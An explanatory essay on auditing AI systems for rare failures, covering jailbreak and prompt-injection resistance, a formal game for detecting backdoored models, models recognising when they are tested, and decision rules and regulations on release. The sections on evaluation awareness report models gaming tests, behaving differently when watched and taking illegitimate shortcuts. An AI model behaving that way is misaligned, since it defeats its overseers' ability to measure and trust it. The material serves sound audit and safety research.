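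Developers have started to report results in this form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's resistance to jailbreaks as a function of the number of attempts an attacker can make, and counts the model as defeated if any attempt produces a harmful answer. The card also covers indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document to redirect the model. The defence's success rate per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 27 on average to succeed at the lower rate and about 480 at the higher one. The chance of withstanding 100 attempts would rise from 2% to 81%, but even at the higher rate the chance of withstanding 1,000 would be only 12%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns which approaches work will do better than these averages.

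Results from a fixed set of attacks can also be misleading. OpenAI built one of its jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score badly. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not contributed to Astra's training, to check whether Astra's new resistance extended beyond the attacks it was trained on. OpenAI also ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so they measure only how hard it is to get past one layer of protection.

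### The backdoor detection game

A builder who has planted a trigger does not have to search. Researchers call such a modification a *backdoor*. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They consider functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to some known class, such as all networks of a given design. The game has four steps:

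1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

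The defender gets a complete description of the function and can draw further random inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

The random draw in step 2 makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input where they differ as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which one was.

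The result depends on the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the functions that output 1 when a sensor reading is above some threshold and 0 otherwise have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single reading but no pair, because none of them outputs 1 for the lower reading and 0 for the higher. The functions that output 1 only between two limits have VC dimension 2. They shatter pairs but not triples, because none of them labels three readings, in increasing order, 1, 0, 1.

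Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class with a large VC dimension d, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity within constant multiples of dε. The defender can therefore win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

A uniform distribution D over d inputs that the class shatters shows why 1/d is the threshold. The attacker flips the answer on one of these inputs, which changes the function on a fraction 1/d of them. Every labelling of the d inputs belongs to the class, so class membership cannot distinguish the altered function from the original.

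The defender can use learning against much smaller changes. He draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function he received, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspect input. The sample is small enough to miss all the altered inputs about four times in five. If dε is small, the sample is also large enough for the new function to approximate the original. He repeats this with new samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the received function's answer.

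With the constants in the proof, he is wrong at most about 15dε of the time. For a trigger region with ε = 10⁻¹² and a VC dimension d of a million, that bound is 15 in a million. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a trillion parameters and the same ε, dε would be about 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing useful.

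A rarer trigger makes this defender's task easier. The defender already has the suspect input, and the rarer the exception, the more it stands out from what one would predict from the rest of the function. A tester's task becomes harder, because the tester has to find the trigger among random inputs, which takes about 1/ε draws.

### Limits on the defender's computation

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so it is not practical for long inputs. Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Under this limit, the VC dimension no longer determines whether a defender can detect triggers. A defender can efficiently detect triggers in any class that a program can learn efficiently, but some classes are easier to defend than to learn.

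Decision trees are an example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its output at the end of a branch. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, one in 2ᵏ reaches the end of a given branch with k tests. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 branches and ε is 10⁻¹². Two trees that disagree on the trigger also disagree on every input that follows the same branches in both, so these two branches must have at least 40 tests between them, and one must have at least 20. In the original tree, a random trigger has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching a branch that long. The long branch is therefore almost certainly in the altered tree, and the defender can detect the trigger by counting tests.

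No such shortcut exists for general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. Other cryptographic results show that black-box testing, which observes only a system's outputs, cannot in general rule out a planted trigger.

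ARC is interested in backdoors because a system that behaves well in training and badly once it notices that training is over resembles a backdoored one. ARC doubts that the learning defence would work on such a system, because the cue would depend on the system's own reasoning instead of a random draw, and a fresh model trained on the same task might develop the same behaviour. But developers, unlike the defender in the game, can observe the whole training process, and ARC thinks this might make detection feasible.

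### How often models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. *EvalDetectBench* treats these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself.

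Other evaluators count how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning. This gives a lower limit on how often the model notices the test, since it may notice without writing it down. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports such counts from a November 2026 study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. Anthropic instead uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and counts the audit records in which awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) quotes the results. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite the Apollo Research and Anthropic figures in the table's first two rows.

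| Model | Measure | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mentioned being tested, in tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentioned being tested, from early to late in training | 20% rising to 80% |
| Six OpenAI models | Mentioned being tested, in a test of respecting warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models | Mentioned being tested, in comparable real use | 4.6% to 23.5% |
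| Claude Opus 5 | Awareness shaped a choice, in audits | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness shaped a choice, in audits | 43% |

Rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in its environments, models very rarely mentioned being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

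### Effects on behaviour

Suppose a model classifies 80% of test inputs and 10% of real requests as tests. It fails on 1% of the inputs it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. The auditor then measures a failure rate of 0.2%, while users experience a rate of 0.9%.

The effect can also go the other way. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognized that it was being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they correctly identified the purpose, but in only 22.8% of those in which they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, which would call for ignoring the warning. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models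 are too few for firm conclusions.

Anthropic has tried suppressing the internal signals of evaluation awareness. It reports, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on its other tests. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the effects of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as "only modest". cheema objects that the report on Mythos 5.2, which has the higher of the two audit rates in the table, contains little about how much or in which direction awareness changes the model's behaviour.

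*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment by an outside researcher, tested the effect more directly. The researcher gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take an illegitimate shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Because only that line changed, the results are good evidence that it caused the drops, but they cover one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

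### Recognition without deception

A model can recognise a test without deceiving anyone. Many tests look artificial, and an honest model that reads context well will notice this as easily as a deceptive one, so noticing is weak evidence of a hidden aim. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6's reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would reason the same way with real users. Fable 5.2 may have taken the added line as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study scored worse when they misread the test, which would be unexpected if they were trying to look safe.

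OpenAI's system card for Astra distinguishes "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Only oversight gaming directly invalidates a test. To find out whether it reflects a hidden aim, an auditor still has to look for signs of deviant behaviour, such as a skilful change of conduct in response to one cue.

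A test can be uninformative if the model recognizes it as a test, even if it has no bad intent. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment when it examined Opus 4.6 before its release. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

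### Making tests resemble use

The auditor's main remedy is to make tests resemble use. In the earlier example, the measured and actual failure rates agree when the model is as likely to mistake a real request for a test as it is to recognize a test. It does not have to believe that every test is real. The simulations built from real ChatGPT traffic came close to this, although OpenAI's classifier was judging finished records, not its own situation.

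Such simulations can still contain clues that they are tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the model family that had written a transcript affected how test-like it looked. The difference remained even when they replaced the last nine messages with ones written by another model. Infobae reports that OpenAI has similarly warned that a model may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool replies.

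In a post on long-running models, OpenAI argues that tests should match the duration of real tasks as well as their distribution. It built new tests from failures it observed during internal use, and found that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in production. Anthropic bases some of its scenarios on real internal transcripts, but Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company does not consider realism sufficient, partly because models may recognise tests more often than its instruments detect.

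OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The auditor therefore has to compare recognition in tests with recognition in real use again for each new model, but before release there is no real use to compare with.

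## How much weight rare failures should carry in a decision

When testing ends, someone has to decide whether to release the system, even if the evidence about its failure probability p is weak. The simplest approach is to compare the good the system does on every input with the harm it does when it fails.

### A rule for release

Let b be the benefit of handling one input and L the loss from one failure. The average gain per input is b − pL, which is positive if

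p < b/L.

If one failure does as much harm as a million inputs do good, L/b is 1,000,000 and the threshold is 10⁻⁶.

This version of the rule compares release with doing nothing. If the system would replace human drivers who fail with probability p₀, withholding it also causes harm, so the threshold rises to p₀ + b/L, where b now covers only the other benefits, such as lower costs.

The auditor doesn't know p, so she has to use another number instead. The table shows three candidates after 10,000 tests without a failure, with a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

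| Number compared with the threshold | Value after 10,000 clean tests | Decision | Clean tests needed for release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% upper bound | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Withhold | 3 million |
| Average of p, uniform prior | 10⁻⁴ | Withhold | 1 million |
| Average of p, log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Withhold | 120,000 |

If she wants to minimise expected loss, she should use her average for p, because expected loss is L times that average. Being fairly confident that p is below the threshold is not enough. With the prior in the last row, she is 63% sure that it is, but the remaining 37% includes values so large that her average is still nine times the threshold.

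The 95% bound is more cautious than the average under a uniform prior and requires about three times as many tests. The size of this safety margin comes from the convention of using 95%, not from the system. At 99%, she would need 4.6 million clean tests.

### The value of further tests

More tests are worth running only if some result would change the decision. For example, suppose a system will handle a billion inputs in its lifetime. Each input brings a benefit of 0.1 cents, and each failure causes a loss of $1,000. The auditor is 90% sure that the failure probability p is 10⁻⁷, in which case releasing the system would gain $900,000. Otherwise p is 10⁻⁵, and releasing it would lose $9 million. The average result of release is a loss of $90,000, so without further evidence she should withhold the system.

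If she could learn p for certain, she would release only the good system and gain $810,000 on average, so no test programme can be worth more than that. The table shows what different programmes are worth if each test costs $1 and she releases the system whenever the results justify it.

| Tests | Value of the information | Value minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| 100,000 | $471,000 | $371,000 |
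| 200,000 | $672,000 | $472,000 |
| 300,000 | $741,000 | $441,000 |

The 10,000 tests are worth nothing because even a clean run would only lower her probability that the system is bad from 10% to 9.1%, and she would still withhold it. A clean run of 100,000 would lower it to 4%, low enough to justify release. Tests beyond about 200,000 cost more than they are worth.

In practice, p is never limited to two possible values, and the best number of tests depends heavily on the prior. The calculation also leaves out the benefits lost while testing delays release and the chance that engineers can fix a failure that testers find.

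### Failures with probability zero

Suppose two obstacle detectors are identical except that one fails when an object is exactly 37 metres away. If distance varies continuously, the probability of an object being at exactly that distance is zero, so the detectors have the same expected loss. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, ranks options by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes, so it gives no reason to prefer either detector.

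Most people would still choose the detector without the flaw. It is better in one possible situation and never worse, so it *weakly dominates* the flawed detector. The principle of weak dominance implies that engineers should remove the flaw if doing so has no downside.

Some philosophers, including Alan Hájek, have proposed using dominance to break ties between options with equal expected utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that this conflicts with one of the theory's own axioms, called Continuity. Her example involves a coin that lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses, but the argument also works for the detectors:

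1. Let A be the detector without the flaw, B the one with it, and C the one with it plus a fee of a dollar.
2. Dominance ranks A above B, and B is clearly better than C.
3. Continuity then requires that some gamble between A and C, with a positive chance of each, is better than B.
4. Every such gamble carries some chance of paying the dollar, and all it offers in return is the removal of a failure with probability zero. Its expected value is therefore lower than B's.

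Anyone who uses dominance to break these ties therefore has to give up Continuity. Kosonen notes that the conflict disappears if dominance covers only situations with positive probability, but then the flaw at 37 metres does not count.

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) weakens this axiom. The decision-maker has a ranked list of probability distributions. She compares options under the top distribution and uses the next one only to break ties. In the paper's example, someone bets on a die that could land on a face, an edge or a corner. Her top distribution gives each of the 6 faces a probability of 1/6. The next gives each of the 12 edges 1/12, and the last gives each of the 8 corners 1/8.

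One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1, and another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. She prefers the first bet if v is more than 1, because the edges cannot outweigh any difference under the top distribution. If v is exactly 1, she prefers the second bet because it also pays on the edges. Someone who gives every possibility a positive probability somewhere in her list never chooses a weakly dominated option.

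In this theory, repairing the flaw at 37 metres is worthwhile if it is free but not if it costs a cent. The theory also defines probabilities conditional on events like "the die landed on an edge", where ordinary conditional probability is undefined. However, Blume and colleagues assume a finite number of states, so an auditor would have to divide the distances into classes before using the theory.

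The main objection to treating such failures as tie-breakers is that the zero probability usually comes from an idealised model. A rangefinder that reports distances between 0 and 100 metres to the nearest 10 centimetres returns "37.0" about once in 1,000 readings. If the detector fails whenever it gets that reading, its failure probability is 10⁻³. Suppose the auditor is 99% sure that the flaw affects only a single exact distance, and thinks that otherwise it affects every distance reported as "37.0". Her expected value for the failure probability p is then 10⁻⁵, ten times the release threshold in the earlier example. She should therefore find out what causes the failure before treating it as only a tie-breaker.

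### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The release rule weights a failure by pL, its probability times its loss, so a large enough loss can rule out release at any probability above zero. If L is 10²⁰ times b, a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is a hundred times too high for release, although no realistic amount of testing could distinguish it from zero.

Philosophers more often discuss tiny chances of enormous gains. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers further trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person almost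 certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such options must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory favours giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain.
- A *timid* theory sometimes permits turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a gain to avoid a slight decrease in its probability.
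- A *non-transitive* theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Theories that maximise expected value are reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. The same problem arises for losses. A theory that is reckless about losses favours many years of certain suffering over a tiny risk of suffering for enough additional years. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend for losses, because further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

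One way to avoid recklessness is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his figure for a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a chance that reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

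Discounting is attractive mainly because it protects people from absurd demands. In a case called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises someone a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a small sum of money. However unlikely the victim thinks the stranger is to deliver, the stranger can promise a reward so large that paying has the higher expected value. An auditor has a similar problem if anyone can block a release by describing a terrible enough catastrophe.

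Another argument for rounding very small probabilities down to zero is that we may not know them well. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes rounding down low objective chances from rounding down low subjective probabilities. A fair coin has an objective chance of 2⁻⁵⁰ of landing tails 50 times in a row, which anyone can calculate. An auditor's estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ for some catastrophe may be little more than a guess, so it is a poor basis for an expensive decision. But the true probability could be much higher than the guess, so ignorance alone does not justify rounding down to zero.

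The arguments against discounting are strong. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore small probabilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A developer who used Condorcet's threshold would have no reason to reduce a failure probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, even though for a system that handles a billion inputs a day, that reduction would cut failures from about 1,000 a day to about one.

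Discounting can also favour an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Kosonen gives an example with a threshold of 3%:

| State | Probability | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49% | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | 1% | $10 | $100 |
| 3 | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | 49% | $0 | $0 |

Someone who follows the rule ignores the $100 prize in both options, because its probability is 1% with A and 2% with B. Among the remaining outcomes, A pays $10 in 50 cases out of 99, an average of $5.05, and B pays $10 in 49 cases out of 98, an average of $5.00. They therefore choose A, although B pays at least as much in every state and $90 more in state 2.

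Kosonen also examines versions of discounting that avoid this result, but finds that they violate another axiom of expected utility theory. Anyone who follows them could therefore accept a series of trades that leads to a certain loss. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads either to verdicts as extreme as those that discounting should prevent, or to circular preferences.

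Beckstead and Thomas's argument against timidity also applies to discounting. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing it to save 10,000 lives in 99% of the successful cases and 999 in the other 1% is clearly an improvement. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes in all, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, so is the whole sequence, but a timid theory has to reject some sequence of this kind.

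### Cutting failures into pieces

Discounting also depends on how finely failures are divided, which is an especially serious problem in a continuous input space. Suppose the distance to an object is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 metres, and the detector fails whenever the distance is between 30 and 40 metres. The failure probability is 10%. If those ten metres are divided into 2,000 half-centimetre slices, the probability that an object falls in any particular slice is 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. Someone who ignores every slice therefore ignores a failure that occurs on 10% of inputs.

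If the input distribution has a density, an evaluator can split any failure region into pieces that each have probability below a threshold t. For a region with probability p, more than p/t pieces of equal probability are enough. Long prompts are already split this way, because nearly every individual prompt has a probability far below any practical threshold.

Barrington calls discounting small probabilities "inescapably partition-sensitive", meaning that the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of receiving x years of happy life, where x is a random number between 0 and 1. Every exact value of x has probability zero, so discounting would discard every outcome. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* makes the same objection about threats to human survival, since a large total risk can consist of many scenarios that are each improbable.

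Kosonen considers one response, which is to treat two outcomes as different only if someone would prefer one to the other. All failures with the same loss then count as one outcome with probability p, and slicing them more finely has no effect. This works if every failure has the same loss L. But if the harm from a crash increases continuously with the speed of impact, each exact amount of harm again has probability zero.

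Beckstead and Thomas propose a better version, *tail discounting*. If the probability of an outcome at least as bad as a given one is below a threshold ε, the given outcome is in the bad tail of the distribution and is used only to break ties. The same rule applies to unusually good outcomes. Dividing an outcome into finer slices makes no difference, because the probability of an outcome at least that bad includes all the slices.

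However, tail discounting ignores the outcomes a safety audit is meant to assess. If p is 10⁻⁶ and ε is 10⁻⁴, every failure is in the bad tail, so an auditor who applied the rule to each input would approve the system no matter how much harm a failure caused. Beckstead and Thomas do not endorse tail discounting either, because they consider it an especially extreme form of timidity.

Whether an auditor can ignore a rare failure also depends on whether she applies the probability threshold to one input or to the whole period of use. A failure that is very improbable on one input can be almost certain over a day of heavy use. According to Kosonen, two defenders of discounting small probabilities, Nicholas Smith and Monton, answer a similar objection by saying that people should evaluate similar choices together. This approach is sensible for a widely used system, and it means most failures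 in an audit are not improbable enough to ignore. Before ignoring a catastrophe, an auditor should add up the probability of all outcomes at least as bad over the system's whole working life.

### Uncertainty about the input distribution

The auditor may be unsure which input distribution the system will face. The table compares three options for a delivery fleet in a city with unpredictable winters. The figures are losses per 1,000 trips in made-up units, and bold marks the option that each rule selects.

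| | Probability | System A | System B | Human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly dry roads | 90% | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Some snow | 8% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Heavy snow | 2% | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| Expected loss | | **3.7** | 4.3 | 10 |
| Worst case (minimax) | | 100 | 12 | **10** |
| Average over the worst 10% | | 28 | **7.2** | 10 |

The expected-loss rule selects system A, which does best on dry roads, because the roads will probably be dry. The *minimax* rule selects the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which is to keep the human drivers. It does not use probabilities, so it would select the same option even if the chance of heavy snow were one in a billion.

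The last row uses *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance that averages the losses over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For system A, the worst 10% consists of some snow and heavy snow, so the average is (8 × 10 + 2 × 100)/10 = 28. The measure equals expected loss when the share is 100% and approaches the worst-case loss as the share shrinks. The choice of share matters little here, because system B has the lowest figure for any share from about 3% to 79%.

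Minimax suits cases where an opponent chooses the conditions, but it needs a limit on what the opponent can choose. If the opponent can send any input, the worst-case loss is L for every system that has any failures, so minimax cannot distinguish a system that fails rarely from one that fails often. A tail average is more useful when the uncertainty comes from weather or changing customers, provided the auditor can defend rough probabilities for the conditions.

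She should also say what she is averaging over. The table averages over possible input distributions. If she instead averages over the worst 1% of individual inputs under one known distribution, and p is below 1%, the tail average is 100 times pL. The tail average then ranks systems that only pass or fail in the same order as expected loss.

### When underestimates cost more

The release rule also determines how much harm a wrong estimate of p does. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁶ and the true p is 10⁻⁵. If an underestimate leads to release, the average loss is 9b per input. If the true p is 10⁻⁷ and an overestimate prevents release, the lost benefit is 0.9b per input, a tenth as much. The loss per input from an overestimate can never exceed b, but from an underestimate it can be nearly L.

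Researchers who compare methods for estimating small probabilities need a score that reflects this difference. Parulekar and Liu propose one with an adjustable exponent a. If r is the estimate and p the true probability, the basic form of the score is

p^(a−2) × ∫ |t − p| t^(−a) dt,

where the integral runs over the probabilities between r and p, and a lower score is better. The factor t^(−a) is largest near zero, so raising a makes underestimates count for more. The factor in front of the integral ensures that a tenfold error counts equally whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The table shows the score for errors of a factor of ten.

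| Exponent a | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Squared error, the usual measure of accuracy in statistics, is a poor choice for a safety audit because it penalises a tenfold overestimate of a failure probability 100 times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. An alternative is to integrate |t − p|/t^k over t between the true probability p and the estimate, where k = 0 gives squared error up to a constant factor. Setting k = 1.5 penalises the two errors equally. Setting k = 2 penalises the underestimate about five times as heavily as the overestimate, and the gap widens for larger errors.

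For exponents of 1 or more, an estimate of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty, so Parulekar and Liu add a small constant to t. They can then compare methods that sometimes return zero, without needing Wu and Hilton's adjustment. The score is also *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting her honest average for the probability.

Parulekar and Liu found that the better method depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, their splitting method beat recombining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. With an exponent of 2, recombining did better because it tends to overestimate. Giving extra weight to the rarest events, where recombining overestimates most, narrowed its advantage but did not reverse it.

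They suggest that auditors assessing catastrophic risks may therefore prefer the method that overestimates. But they did not test larger models, where that method might not overestimate. An auditor can instead use the more accurate method with a stricter release threshold, which lets other people see how much caution she has added and argue about it.

### Limits in regulations

Civil aviation regulators limit the probability of each catastrophic failure condition to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They based this limit on a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those accidents caused by aircraft systems. They therefore aimed for at most one accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million hours. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, they allowed each a hundredth of that total.

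The limit therefore depends on how engineers divide failures into conditions. If a manufacturer could split one condition into ten and apply the limit to each, it could accept ten times the risk. Aviation authorities require more rigorous development for software whose failure would have worse consequences, but they do not ask for a numerical probability of software errors.

The UN rules for automated driving set no comparable figure. Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers must provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft safety case as an argument that any remaining risk is below that level. UN News reports that manufacturers must also have audited safety management and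 monitor their vehicles after deployment. Without a set figure, two manufacturers could use different values of b/L and both argue that their remaining risk is reasonable.

Laws on general-purpose AI set numerical thresholds, but not for how improbable a catastrophe must be before a developer may release a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, defines a catastrophe partly by its size, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident, but it gives no probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".
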